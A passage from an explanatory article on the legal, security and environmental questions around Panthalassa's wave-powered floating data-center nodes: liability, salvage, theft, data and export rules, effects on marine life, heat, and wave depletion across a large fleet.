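If a node damaged a ship, a court would normally divide the loss according to fault, so broken lights or failed steering would count against Panthalassa. American law sometimes lets a vessel's owner limit its liability to the vessel's value after the accident, which for a sunken node is almost nothing. The limit doesn't apply if the owner knew about the cause. Panthalassa might struggle to use the limit because its own staff design and direct the nodes.

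The 2007 Nairobi wreck removal convention requires shipowners to pay for removing dangerous wrecks, mainly within 200 nautical miles of member countries' coasts, and to insure ships of 300 gross tons or more. It covers floating craft, but the United States hasn't joined. Sinking a node on purpose, unlike losing one by accident, would need a permit under American ocean-dumping law.

An uncrewed node still belongs to its owner, even after someone else rescues it. Under the 1989 Salvage Convention, the rescuer of a vessel in danger can claim a reward up to the value saved. The owner can refuse help if the refusal is reasonable. The 400-kilowatt node in the earlier cost model is worth about $13.75 million with its servers, so even a 10 percent award would be nearly $1.4 million.

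Taking a working node, or breaking into one for its chips, would be theft and possibly piracy, which any country may prosecute. Catching the thieves hundreds of miles from the nearest patrol boat would be harder than prosecuting them. Thieves could also find the node by following the position beacon that warns ships.

Governments could seize nodes too. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American naval research drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Foreign warships generally can't board a registered merchant ship without its flag state's consent, but they may board one with no nationality. Clear registration would therefore give a node some legal protection.

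Model weights are easier to steal than a hull and may be worth far more. Panthalassa can encrypt the weights on the drives, but the GPUs need them decrypted to answer a request. A secure node would have to detect a break-in and erase the encryption keys before an intruder reached the hardware. Until outside experts test such a system, cautious customers may prefer to run open models, whose weights anyone can already download.

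### Which country's data and chip rules apply

American law would apply aboard a node registered in the United States. But most data and AI laws depend on who runs the service and who uses it, so moving the computers offshore changes little. The European Union's privacy law covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they process the data. The EU's AI Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. American authorities can demand data that a US provider controls, even if the server is abroad.

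Rules about where data may be sent are hard to apply to a node. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, but the high seas belong to no country. Regulators might treat a node as part of its flag state, though this is untested. A customer whose contract requires data to stay in Germany probably couldn't use a node.

American export controls still apply to advanced American chips abroad, and they depend largely on the destination, the user and the purpose. Towing a loaded node into a Chilean port would clearly be an export to Chile. A node that leaves Washington State under an American flag and stays in international waters has no destination country, and officials' application of the rules to that case is untested. A foreign flag or a foreign buyer would make a license requirement more likely. Hutchins's article doesn't cover data or chip exports.

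### Effects on marine life

Because the node has no anchor, it does not disturb the seabed. It also largely avoids the danger examined in *Entanglement risk of marine animals in the mooring lines* (Hemery, Copping and Jones, 2026). Lost fishing nets could still catch on its hull and trap animals.

The United Nations' *Marine infrastructure outside of coastal areas* lists noise, vibration, habitat loss and invasive species among the pressures from offshore structures. Monitoring of wave devices has been fairly reassuring so far. In its 2024 State of the Science report, the international research group OES-Environmental judged that noise and habitat changes from small numbers of marine energy devices were unlikely to do serious harm.

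Most of that evidence comes from moored machines, few of which fire jets of water into a reservoir. Panthalassa has not published underwater sound recordings from its prototypes. Recordings would be useful because the company tested in a strait that endangered killer whales use.

A slow-moving node is much less likely than a ship to injure a whale, but its open tube can draw in small animals and throw them toward the turbine. If each wave replaced 1 percent of the water in the tube, as in the earlier example, a node would take in about 42,000 cubic meters of new water a day, and 5,000 nodes would take in about 210 million. That is more than 20 times what California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant draws for cooling. The open ocean holds less plankton than coastal water, and some animals would survive the trip, but the effect should be measured before a large deployment.

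Floating objects also attract fish, which is why tuna fleets set out rafts. Nodes could shelter fish or just concentrate them for fishing boats, which would then come close to the hulls. Barnacles and other organisms attached to the hulls could travel back to port. In a 2017 study in *Science*, Carlton and colleagues documented 289 Japanese species that crossed the Pacific on debris from the 2011 tsunami. Cleaning each hull before it entered a harbor would reduce this risk.

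The coating could also pollute the water. Many ships use paint that releases copper to kill marine growth. At a typical rate of 0.1 grams per square meter a day, an 85-meter node with 2,100 square meters of painted steel would release about 77 kilograms of copper a year. Panthalassa may use something else, since it expects its coatings to last 15 years and copper paints usually wear out well before that.

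### Heat and crowded fleets

Heat is the smallest of these concerns. By the earlier cooling formula, Ocean-4's full 200 kilowatts would warm a flow of 1 cubic meter of seawater per second by about 0.05 degrees Celsius, and the heat would then spread into the surrounding sea. Wave energy also turns into heat when waves break, so a node mostly changes where the warming happens.

Even a gigawatt fleet would warm the sea very little. With 5,000 nodes a kilometer apart, the heat would average 0.2 watts per square meter, compared with more than 100 from sunlight. If a current of 0.1 meters per second carried the heat away through the top 50 meters of water, the fleet would warm that water by less than a thousandth of a degree. Placing the nodes 100 meters apart would raise the warming to almost a hundredth of a degree.

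A dense fleet would have a much larger effect on the waves. In a 3-meter, 10-second sea, the 71-kilometer front facing the fleet carries about 3.1 gigawatts. Generating 1 gigawatt would remove at least a third of that, leaving calmer water behind the fleet and less power for the nodes at the back. In a 2-meter, 8-second sea, the front carries only about 1.1 gigawatts, so the fleet couldn't come close to full output. Panthalassa would have to spread its nodes much more widely to keep their chips running. That would also make their effects on marine life less concentrated, but it would put the nodes in the way of more ships.
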